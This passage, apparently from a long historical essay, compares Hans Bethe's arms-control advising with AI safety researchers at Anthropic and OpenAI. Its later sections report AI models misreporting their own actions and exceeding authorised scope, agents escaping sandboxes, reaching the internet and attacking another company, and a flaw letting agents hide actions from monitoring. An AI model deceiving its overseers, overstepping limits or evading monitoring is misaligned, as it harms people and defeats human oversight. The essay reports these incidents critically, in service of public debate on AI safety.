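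The panel wrote a paper against the MIRV, but Bethe said "we didn't make it terribly strong" because the panel's main concern was the ABM. Some of the military designers had presented the MIRV as an excellent way to overcome an ABM system. Bethe thought this dishonest, since they wanted more offensive power, but he admitted that the claim had some merit. It followed from his own argument that more warheads would overwhelm a defence.

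The United States deployed MIRVs, and so did the Soviet Union, whose larger missiles could carry more of them. Bethe thought the missed opportunity to prevent this was probably more significant than some of the others he listed. He and his colleagues had helped to stop a defence that would not have worked, but they had opposed MIRVs less strongly, even though those weapons did work.

### Star Wars and the appeal of 1995

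In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space. Bethe and Weisskopf were at a White House dinner that day, where Teller lobbied for their support. Teller and his colleagues had just briefed Bethe at Livermore on one of the proposed weapons, an X-ray laser. Bethe declined to go on television that night and persuaded his allies not to hold a press conference the next day, because he first wanted to work out whether the laser would change the argument that defence cost more than offence.

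He decided that it would not. The laser had to rise high enough to see a Soviet missile over the curve of the earth while the missile's engines were still burning. The Soviets could fit engines that burned out sooner, and the laser would then need a much more expensive rocket to reach its position in half the time. If the engines burned out inside the atmosphere, the laser could not hit the missile even while they were burning, because X-rays travel only a short way through air.

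Bethe, Garwin, Gottfried and others published a report on the whole program through the Union of Concerned Scientists in March 1984. The report greatly overestimated how many satellites the system would need. Gottfried found the error, and the group announced and corrected it but still concluded that the Soviets could defeat the system more cheaply than the Americans could build it. Members of Congress held up copies of the report as they questioned officials. Garwin and von Hippel write that this criticism "contributed significantly" to the loss of support in Congress, after which the program lost most of its funding.

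The United States continued to pursue missile defence under other names. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) lists American programs from the 1950s to the present, including a ground-based system from 2001 and the Golden Dome now under discussion. Bethe was still campaigning against such systems in old age. *National Missile Defense*, a magazine article scornful of the opponents, mentions a letter against one such system that Bethe drafted and 50 Nobel laureates signed. The limit on missile defence that he had helped to win lasted thirty years, until the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

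At Los Alamos in 1995, Bethe called on weapons scientists everywhere to withhold their skills from work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to Briggle, he had earlier argued that scientists should not refuse weapons work as a group, especially during the Cold War, because they would be setting themselves up as a political authority above everyone else. By 1995, he believed the political situation had changed enough to justify a collective refusal.

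Garwin and Gottfried call the appeal his testament on nuclear weapons. Neither they nor von Hippel credits it with any result. Complying with it would have required a far greater sacrifice in 1950.

### What Bethe thought he had achieved

By May 1982 Bethe had spent a quarter of a century advising and arguing. In the second part of Bethe's interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Martin Sherwin suggested that there must have been some successes, since surely not everything proposed had been built. Bethe replied, "Nothing important," and the only important exception he could think of was the ABM.

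Bethe's answer was a little too gloomy. Sherwin had asked about weapons that nobody built, so the answer left out the 1963 treaty, and Reagan had not yet announced his program. Even so, few people were better placed to judge. If Bethe could name only one important weapon that the United States had decided against, he can hardly have thought that he and the other critics had done much to restrain the arms race.

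In the same interview Bethe listed the occasions when he thought the United States might have slowed the race, several of them at times when he had some access to the people in charge. One was the proposal to postpone the Mike test in 1952. Bethe thought that if Truman had left the decision to Eisenhower, Eisenhower might have delayed the test further, and an agreement might have been possible after Stalin's death. Garwin and Gottfried doubt that an agreement was possible, because the memoirs of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov indicate that his government would never have considered one. Bethe heard about the proposal from Oppenheimer around the time of the test, but said he had not realized then how good an idea it was.

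Bethe saw another missed chance to limit missiles in 1961, when it became clear that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Kennedy had claimed during his election campaign. Bethe thought Kennedy could have stopped at 200 of the new Minuteman missiles instead of building about a thousand. He called it "really a sin" that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had not told Kennedy to stop there. If the museum's dates are right, Bethe was on PSAC himself that year, and he did not claim to have suggested the limit either.

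Staying close to the government is valuable because nobody can predict when an opportunity will come. Bethe was close to it in 1952, probably in 1961, and again in 1967. By his own account, he recognized the 1952 opportunity too late, and when the 1967 one came, he put his effort into something else.

### Where his standing came from

Bethe thought officials listened to him because he had worked on nuclear weapons. Briggle, citing Schweber, quotes him as saying that through such work "one earns the right to be heard" about what to do with the weapons. If he was right, a physicist who refused to do that work should have had much less influence.

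Hans Bethe's wartime post had already earned him the right to be heard before he joined the hydrogen bomb effort. He spoke to the GAC and on Eleanor Roosevelt's television program in the months when he was refusing to work on the bomb. His scientific reputation kept growing for reasons unrelated to weapons, and he won the Nobel Prize in 1967, a few months before the ABM article.

The closest comparison to Bethe is Weisskopf, who also worked at wartime Los Alamos but refused to help with the hydrogen bomb. In 1983 the White House invited both men to the same dinner, and Weisskopf also signed replies to Reagan's supporters. He was less prominent than Bethe as a government adviser, but he spent part of the early 1960s in Geneva running CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would explain some of the difference. Bethe's one obvious advantage in 1983 was his briefing at Livermore. However,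 he had consulted for Los Alamos since 1946 and could perhaps have kept that kind of access by working only on fission weapons.

Other inside advisers are not known to have worked on the hydrogen bomb. George Kistiakowsky, who had directed explosives work at Los Alamos during the war, became Eisenhower's science adviser, and Wiesner, an electrical engineer, became Kennedy's. Both had more direct access to a president than Bethe did. In December 1965 two younger men, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, wrote a paper arguing against missile defence, more than two years before Bethe and Garwin's article.

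People outside the government also affected the test ban. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in Britain, had left the wartime bomb project on moral grounds. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* describes how he calculated, from 1954, that American tests released much more radioactivity than the government admitted, and how newspaper coverage of his findings increased public anger. In 1957, Linus Pauling started an appeal against testing and collected the signatures of 2,000 American scientists within two weeks.

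The terms of the 1963 treaty suggest that these outsiders mattered at least as much as the experts in Geneva. The treaty stopped the tests that spread fallout, which the public feared, and allowed the underground tests that mainly worried specialists. Pauling won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962, and Rotblat shared the prize for 1995. Their work did not require them to assess secret weapon designs for the president, which neither could have done.

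The best argument that Bethe's hydrogen bomb work helped him is that it protected him. Paul Rubinson's *Redefining Science*, a history of scientists who opposed nuclear weapons, treats the verdict on Oppenheimer as an ultimatum to other scientists about what kind of advice the government would accept. Strauss, who still chaired the AEC in 1957, might well have seen another Oppenheimer in a physicist who had called the hydrogen bomb morally wrong in 1950 and then stayed away from it, but Bethe could point to his eight months of work on Mike.

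This protection was probably worth something in the late 1950s, when the White House could easily have chosen a less controversial physicist. There is much less reason to think it mattered in 1968 or 1983, when the hydrogen bomb dispute was old and Bethe was one of the most eminent physicists in the country. Working on the bomb did not guarantee influence either. Oppenheimer had supported the Teller–Ulam design and still lost his clearance. Teller, who did more for the bomb than anybody, used his influence to block a complete test ban and promote missile defence.

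### Did the advisers restrain the system or serve it?

Most of the favourable accounts of Bethe come from people who worked with him. Garwin and Gottfried wrote the 1984 report with him, and von Hippel worked with both Bethe and Garwin. The historian Schweber, who compares Bethe with Oppenheimer in *In the Shadow of the Bomb* (2000), reached a similar view. They judge Bethe mainly by the limits he helped to bring about, and the treaties of 1963 and 1972 did impose real limits.

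In the abstract of his dissertation, *Containing science*, Rubinson names Bethe, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner as men who tried to restrain the arms race from within the government, and concludes that the result was "the consistent defeat of scientists' dissent". The government questioned the loyalty of scientists who gave moral reasons, and countered technical arguments by promoting other scientists with equally technical replies, as in the dispute over underground cavities.

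Rubinson also argues that by the late 1950s a new group of advisers was willing to leave out moral objections in order to have influence. Bethe's public writing does change in this direction. In 1950 he called the moral question the most important one, while his 1968 article explained how to defeat an interceptor. Technical arguments were easier for Congress to use, but engineers can answer them by building something better, as Bethe knew from 1951. According to Rubinson, grassroots campaigners revived the claim that nuclear weapons were simply immoral in the 1980s.

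Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, makes a harsher case in *Strange Stability* (2025). In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says the famous advisers were never independent. They were attached to weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, and they always argued for more research and development. He says they dismissed disarmament as unrealistic and ended up "serving forces they claimed to control and even to oppose", sometimes without realizing it.

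In January 2026 Wilson applied this argument to Bethe and Garwin in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that they became public opponents of missile defence while continuing to work on it privately for the government. The Bulletin then published four replies, including two by people with a personal interest, von Hippel and Garwin's son Tom, and one by Herbert Lin.

The fourth came from the historian Barton Bernstein, whose *Responsibility in scholarship* (2026) goes through Wilson's evidence document by document. Wilson says that in 1960 Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defence. Bernstein finds the letter behind this claim ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million. Wilson also quotes a report of October 1965 in which the strategic panel supported further design and research. Bernstein points out that the panel warned early in the same report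 that deploying a defence might be to the "long-term net disadvantage of the United States". The panel may have supported research as a concession to supporters of missile defence, so that it could refuse the rest of what they wanted.

Wilson also suggests that the two physicists "seem to have calculated" that they could publicly oppose the Pentagon and remain insiders. Bernstein answers that they were open about doing both. In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every senator to oppose Safeguard, Nixon's version of the system, and said in the letter that he had contributed to the concepts behind it.

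Bernstein is more convincing on the charge of deceit, at least as it applies to Garwin. Opposing the deployment of a system is also consistent with advising the government to keep studying it. In the 1982 interview, Bethe recommended much the same policy for the hydrogen bomb in hindsight, saying the United States should have developed it but held off testing unless the Soviets tested first.

Wilson's broader criticism is that, even without deceit, a critic who supports research while opposing deployment helps keep the project available for the next president who wants it. Missile defence has been revived several times. Officials can also easily misuse secret advice. Primack and von Hippel, who sympathized with the advisers, found that officials publicly misrepresented confidential advice about how well Sentinel and Safeguard would work. An adviser could correct the record only by going public,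 as Garwin did. This brought him into conflict with Nixon's administration, and Nixon abolished PSAC in 1973.

It is much harder to show that disarmament would have had a better chance if the advisers had stayed outside government. Washington had ignored the scientists who asked for disarmament in the 1940s, before most of the later advisory system existed. Wilson's dissertation (2014) gives a more mixed picture, in which arms control experts rallied with local residents and criticized defence policy before Congress while also using their White House connections. This combination worked in the dispute over Sentinel.

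Records of Bethe's private advice could settle some of this, but other historians can no longer check six of the documents Wilson cites from Bethe's archived papers. The government has closed them to researchers in that archive on national security grounds.

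## Safety researchers inside AI companies and the hydrogen bomb precedent

Several people who work at the leading AI companies believe the technology they are helping to build could kill everyone. Some stay for reasons close to the two Bethe gave in 1968: somebody else would build it anyway, and an insider may be able to make it less dangerous. Most of the recent argument concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes a rival called Claude and has long presented itself as the company most worried about safety. Both employ researchers to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Many of these researchers worry less about today's systems than about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They think it could arrive quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

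### Comparisons with weapons physicists

Writers often compare AI researchers with the Manhattan Project physicists who built the atomic bomb, but rarely with the physicists who worked on the hydrogen bomb after opposing it. Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* starts from the 1939 letter in which Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to get the bomb before Germany did. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) told an audience that included many AI workers that those with deep worries seemed to be in a similar position to the Manhattan Project's participants. He had recently met a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent. When Nielsen asked why anyone who believed that would work there, the person replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

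That person was not making an insider argument, since a house and a car do nothing to reduce the risk. The Manhattan Project is also a loose comparison for people who do make that argument. Physicists who joined it generally wanted the United States to have the bomb before Germany, whatever their misgivings. Bethe had called the hydrogen bomb morally wrong before he worked on it, which is much closer to the position of a researcher who joins an AI company while thinking nobody should build superintelligence.

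Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, comes closest to comparing AI safety researchers with Bethe himself. He read Benjamin Wilson's history of the arms control experts and listed what reminded him of AI debates in 2026, including technologists who argue that only more research on a dangerous system can protect people from it. He advises readers to ask how a truth-teller with inside knowledge gained that access, and who benefits from the claims. But he discusses Bethe's criticism of missile defence in the 1960s, not his work on the hydrogen bomb, and he takes Wilson's account of Bethe's motives largely on trust, although Barton Bernstein had already disputed it.

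The physicist and blogger Spicker thinks most physics students take from the history of the bomb the lesson that the decision was going to be made anyway, and that it was better to have principled scientists involved. He believed this for a long time and is now less sure. He had Anthropic in mind, but he too was writing about the atomic bomb.

### Opponents and supporters on the staff

Bethe's case is a precedent only for people who oppose what their company is building, and many safety researchers do not. Someone who thinks advanced AI is worth having, and wants it to behave well, is more like an engineer who works on the safety of nuclear reactors. They may be wrong about the risks, but they do not have to explain why they are helping to build something they oppose.

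In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. NDTV quotes him as writing that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that he thought the risk from present models was low. His position is harder to classify because someone with these views could want Anthropic either to stop or to continue carefully.

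Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he mostly studied the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave the technology a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He wrote that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk" on everyone alive. He thought that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any of these companies, Anthropic included, to try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

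He wants everyone to stop together under an enforced agreement, and did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. While no such agreement exists, he is willing to work at one of the companies. Fermi and Rabi took a similar position when they helped with the hydrogen bomb after the US government ignored their plan for a mutual pledge.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Anthropic hired Carlsmith to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, which he calls its constitution or spec. He himself raised an obvious objection to this work, that the most dangerous AI would probably ignore its instructions, so better instructions would not help. He gave the objection some weight, but answered that even an obedient system could do terrible things if its instructions were badly drafted, and that there may be many cases between plain obedience and plain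 disobedience where the wording matters. He also thought he was unusually well suited to the job.

His more general defence has two parts. The first is that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, even though it helps speed up the race. It can study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models and publish what it finds, show competitors what good practice looks like, and support regulation with the credibility of an industry leader. Comparing the industry with and without Anthropic, he writes, "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case", though he admits that the comparison depends on what its staff would be doing instead.

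He then argues that he might be right to work there even if the company did more harm than good, because what counts is the effect of his own work. But he also says that, as a first approximation, anybody who joins an institution should expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing. This fits what happened to Bethe, who came to look for flaws in the hydrogen bomb and was helping to finish it two years later.

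Carlsmith also uses the argument that somebody else would do it, but more narrowly than Bethe did. He does not believe that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the present risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is "the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways instead". He notes that people can easily abuse this excuse, for example by saying that others will build it anyway when they want to be part of the action.

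If every company accepts the excuse, they may all build something that each would rather nobody built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all stopped. One response is to behave as you would want everybody in your position to behave. Carlsmith replies that some competitors plan to continue regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. In 1950 many Americans assumed the same about the Soviet Union, and neither government ever asked the other whether it would hold back.

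Carlsmith's reasons fit together better than Bethe's. Bethe could not be both easy to replace and important to the search for a disproof. Carlsmith can say that the harmful part of the project would go ahead anyway, since other people would build powerful AI without him or Anthropic, but that few of them would write Claude's constitution as well as he could.

That works only if the two parts can be separated, and they can be only partly. Customers pay for Claude's character, among other things. If Carlsmith makes Claude more honest and sensible, he probably also makes it more popular, and the extra revenue helps Anthropic train the next model. Whether the tradeoff is worth it depends on how much his work reduces the danger, which nobody can measure yet.

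Carlsmith also worried that taking the job would make him appear to endorse the company. Bradbury had wanted Bethe at Los Alamos partly for his reputation, and Bethe is not known to have publicly told other physicists in 1950 that he had returned hoping the bomb would fail. Carlsmith published his essay partly to show how limited his endorsement was. One reader, Greg Colbourn, replied that it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

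### The researchers who left

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and about four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrases for the press but express fear in private.

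According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. Their researchers saw the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make this decision alone.

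Every AI company can argue that somebody else will do it if they don't, so good intentions inside any one company will not end the race. Only somebody with power over all of them can. Coxon told AFP in November that "the only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action" (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, The Standard, 2026). He would have liked to do safety research but thought there was not enough time left for it.

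Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that Coxon also called for a pause on the most advanced models in 2027 so that competitors could catch up. Bethe wrote in 1954 that anyone engaged in a race clearly had to try to win it. Coxon's proposal makes sense only if losing to a rival is less dangerous than the race itself, and Bethe came to roughly the same view about a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

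Coxon had helped to train the models; he was not a safety researcher who had tried and failed to restrain his employer. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had worked on its safeguards, so his experience ought to be a better test of inside work. But Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* describes a letter in which he wrote that he had achieved what he had hoped to and was proud of it. He was leaving because of a series of connected crises, including AI and bioterrorism.

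Earlier departures had other causes. According to Fortune (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned a year later amid disputes over how much to prioritize safety. Hinton's reason looks weaker now, at least at Anthropic, where Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of human extinction under his own name while running a research team.

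### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Bethe had hoped that bad results would stop the hydrogen bomb, and in September 2026 bad results did stop the release of an AI model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

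Safety staff very probably made a difference here. Somebody had to design the tests, run them and decide what counted as a pass, and without that work OpenAI might have learned about the problem from its customers. It is less clear that safety staff could have blocked the release if the company's leaders had wanted to go ahead. OpenAI had other reasons for caution. An experimental model had already got into an Australian health database, and the company was reviewing what its other models had done. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is also a poor product, so even a company unconcerned about the risk of human extinction might have held it back.

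Jain said nothing that suggests opposition to building such models. Jain described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off, as someone would who expects to release a better version. The closest figure from 1950 is Ulam, whose discouraging calculations were hard to dismiss because he had no moral objection to the bomb. The Astra decision is a good reason to have honest testers inside a company, but they do not have to oppose building the models.

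OpenAI gave up a release date but still had the model. Three days after the announcement, the company resumed training its most advanced systems. When a model fails a test, its engineers also learn what to fix, much as Teller learned from Ulam's calculations that he needed another design.

### Two pauses and a dropped promise

OpenAI also paused some of its training twice in the late summer of 2026. In July its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had moved resources towards safety and had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment for running systems that developers do not yet trust. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training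 of its most capable models.

The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which the company said the agents had discovered unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its monitoring and restarted training on 1 October. Outsiders read about the repairs three weeks later, when the company published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October.

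OpenAI's two pauses slowed its work much more than physicists inside the hydrogen bomb effort managed to slow theirs. Bethe could not get the Mike test postponed by two weeks. But both pauses followed incidents, and a company whose agents have attacked another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate, whatever its alignment researchers think. Safety and security staff presumably mattered more once training had stopped, when the company had to work out what had gone wrong and how to prevent it from happening again.

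Their success in securing the training environment also shortened the pause. Had they failed, OpenAI would have had to choose between waiting longer and taking a risk it had just admitted was serious. A supporter of the technology would see a quick, competent repair as the job of safety staff, but an opponent who took part in it would have helped the company get back to work in a week and a half, much as Bethe helped solve the design problems that threatened Mike in the spring of 1952.

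Outside reviewers with access to company systems did some of the checking. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot project earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Such reviewers don't depend on the company for their careers, but they see only what it agrees to show them.

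Anthropic's staff had less success in keeping a promise that many of them presumably valued. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

Carlsmith had written three months earlier that the possibility of such revisions showed the limits of voluntary policies, especially as competition grew, and that he wished he were more confident that Anthropic would leave the race if that became the right thing to do. It is not known how its safety researchers divided over the change, and some may have thought that a pause by one company would achieve nothing. Unlike the physicists of 1950, who never obtained a condition for stopping, a company full of people worried about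 AI had written one down and then removed it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the company by listing things it did to its own disadvantage. The list, which appears in the blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes supporting a California safety law, delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biological questions very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who cited the weakened policy, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which repeats Bethe's argument for winning the race almost word for word.

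The blogger accepts that the items on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks Anthropic had to do several of them for other reasons. The list is still some evidence that a company founded and staffed by worried people behaves differently from one that is not. It is weaker evidence that any particular employee made a difference, because a cautious chief executive might have done the same things without being asked.

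### The July letter and Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed. No physicist at Los Alamos could have organised anything like it. The twelve physicists who issued a public statement against the hydrogen bomb in February 1950 were outside the program, and Truman had already decided to pursue the bomb.

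The employees plainly caused the letter, though not all the signers were safety researchers. They may also have made it easier for their employers to say similar things. In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps how serious the stakes are. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who felt unable to slow down safely on their own and wanted governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint. Later in September Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined others in calling for a slower pace.

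It is hard to find a training run that anyone slowed because of the letter, and the known pauses had other causes. By November Anthropic was selling shares to the public. In its presentation to investors, Tom Brown, one of its founders, said the company expected its gains in training efficiency to speed up further as it approached recursive self-improvement, with Claude finding some of the improvements itself. A company gives up little by endorsing a letter that does not bind it to anything. The signers had the stronger option of refusing together to do certain work, as Bethe recommended to weapons scientists in 1995. Anthropic could replace Coxon fairly easily, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have struggled to replace a thousand employees at once.

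Coxon reached far more people by leaving than he could have by staying. His post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), compared with roughly one million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. He was 27, had been at Anthropic for a few months, and had no great reputation to lose. Bethe could hope that officials would listen to him for decades because he was already one of the best known physicists in the country, but a junior employee who stays may wait a long time for that kind of standing.

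But Coxon succeeded partly because of people who had stayed. Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the same company, began his reply by saying that Coxon was correct. If Hubinger had contradicted him or kept quiet, people could much more easily have dismissed a young man's resignation as a publicity stunt. The resignation drew attention, and the staff who remained confirmed that Coxon was describing real opinions inside the company. Bethe had no such ally at Los Alamos in 1950, when almost everyone he met there was hostile.

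Some politicians responded at once. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who cited the resignations and models breaking out of their laboratories as reasons for federal oversight of advanced systems. A bill would pause advanced AI development until safety rules were in place. The Pentagon rejected the warning, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed everybody. Coxon's warning reached a huge audience but did not deter investors, who valued Anthropic at 1.5 trillion dollars ten weeks after he resigned.

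### Company decisions, secrecy and shares

In several ways, an opponent inside an AI company is better placed than Bethe was. Truman had ordered the hydrogen bomb, and nobody Bethe worked with at Los Alamos could cancel it. An AI company's managers can halt a training run, as OpenAI's did twice, so an employee who wants a pause has to persuade people inside the company.

The leaders of AI companies can change their minds again just as quickly, and they have competitors. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would continue, whereas no private firm would have carried on the American hydrogen bomb program if Truman had stopped it. This is why company leaders have started asking the government to restrain them all. In 1950, scientists asked for restraint and the government pressed ahead.

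Shareholders may also limit what a company's leaders can do. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Michaël Trazzi asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he took Anthropic out of the race. As Trazzi understood the arrangements in November 2024, a trust meant to protect the company's mission chose three of its five directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust. Carlsmith, writing a year before the company had public shareholders, was also wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost.

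Secrecy is much looser at AI companies than it was on the hydrogen bomb project. In the spring of 1950, consultants on the bomb could not publicly discuss even its unclassified physics. Before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his own work there. He can publish freely on anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He also expected subtler pressures from colleagues and from readers who would now see him as an Anthropic employee. He said that finding he could not write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

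People who leave are not entirely free to speak either. Anthropic once used secret agreements that barred former staff from criticising it, though Carlsmith reports that it no longer does. Coxon still has a confidentiality agreement. In November he said that a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors had been an important factor in his resignation. The chart shows how much less computing the company needs to train a given model than it used to. He could not have seen that version before he left, since its line runs to October 2026, but he evidently knew the trend. The vertical axis has no numbers and a footnote calls the points illustrative, so Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dismissed the chart as having no content. Coxon told readers he wished he could give the absolute figures, and Bethe would have recognised the difficulty of arguing in public from evidence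 that cannot be shown.

Money is the largest difference that counts against the AI insider. Bethe earned a professor's salary, and Mike's success did not make him richer. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, which usually vest, or become the employee's property, only after a set period. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his would have vested. This made him more believable, and he told reporters that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he called "blood money" at Stanford University in November, explaining that he was keeping them because he liked money. After some ridicule, he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations.

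Carlsmith also saw that an employee with shares stands to lose money if the company chooses safety over growth. The employee could lose the most over the company's most important decision, whether to drop out altogether. He planned to live so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value. When readers pressed him, he said that he would accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for ordinary reasons such as family and security, and that he might give them up later. This is an honest answer, but it leaves him a hard choice later. Officials in Thomson's effectiveness trap risk only their influence by objecting, while an AI researcher may also risk a fortune.

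### No proof to hope for

Bethe's first reason for returning to Los Alamos has no real counterpart among the AI researchers discussed here, none of whom joined a company hoping to prove that superintelligence is impossible. The closest is the hope of showing that a system is too dangerous to build or release, and Carlsmith lists studying alarming behaviour in models among the useful things a company can do. Such a demonstration has the same weakness as Ulam's calculations, because it applies to one model and a rival can always claim that its own is different.

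No calculation at Los Alamos could have made a hydrogen bomb harmless, but AI systems have peaceful uses, and if alignment research succeeds, people might be able to build very powerful ones safely. Carlsmith argues that this research would be needed even after a global pause, since most proposals for a pause are meant to allow time for it. The chance that it will succeed is the best reason to think that someone who opposes building such systems might do more good inside an AI company than Bethe could at Los Alamos. But that person may not remain an opponent, because each improvement in safety makes the next model easier to justify.

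Carlsmith describes the best available plan as either getting lucky or quickly solving the problem with AI systems that nobody fully trusts. He does not claim that the research is close to succeeding, and working the plan out in detail made him more pessimistic.

An opponent who joins on these terms needs some idea of what would count as failure. Bethe never named a result that would make him leave. Carlsmith has gone a little further by treating limits on his writing as a strong reason to leave. He also says he aspires to admit it and go if he concludes that joining was a mistake, although he expects that the most likely reason for leaving would be more useful work elsewhere. One early Anthropic employee has claimed to keep a written set of lines and to be ready to quit if the company crosses any of them. Carlsmith also thinks a time may come when Anthropic itself should drop out of the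 race. His essay does not name the conditions that would make that a good idea, and a reader, Michael Dickens, asked him what they would be.
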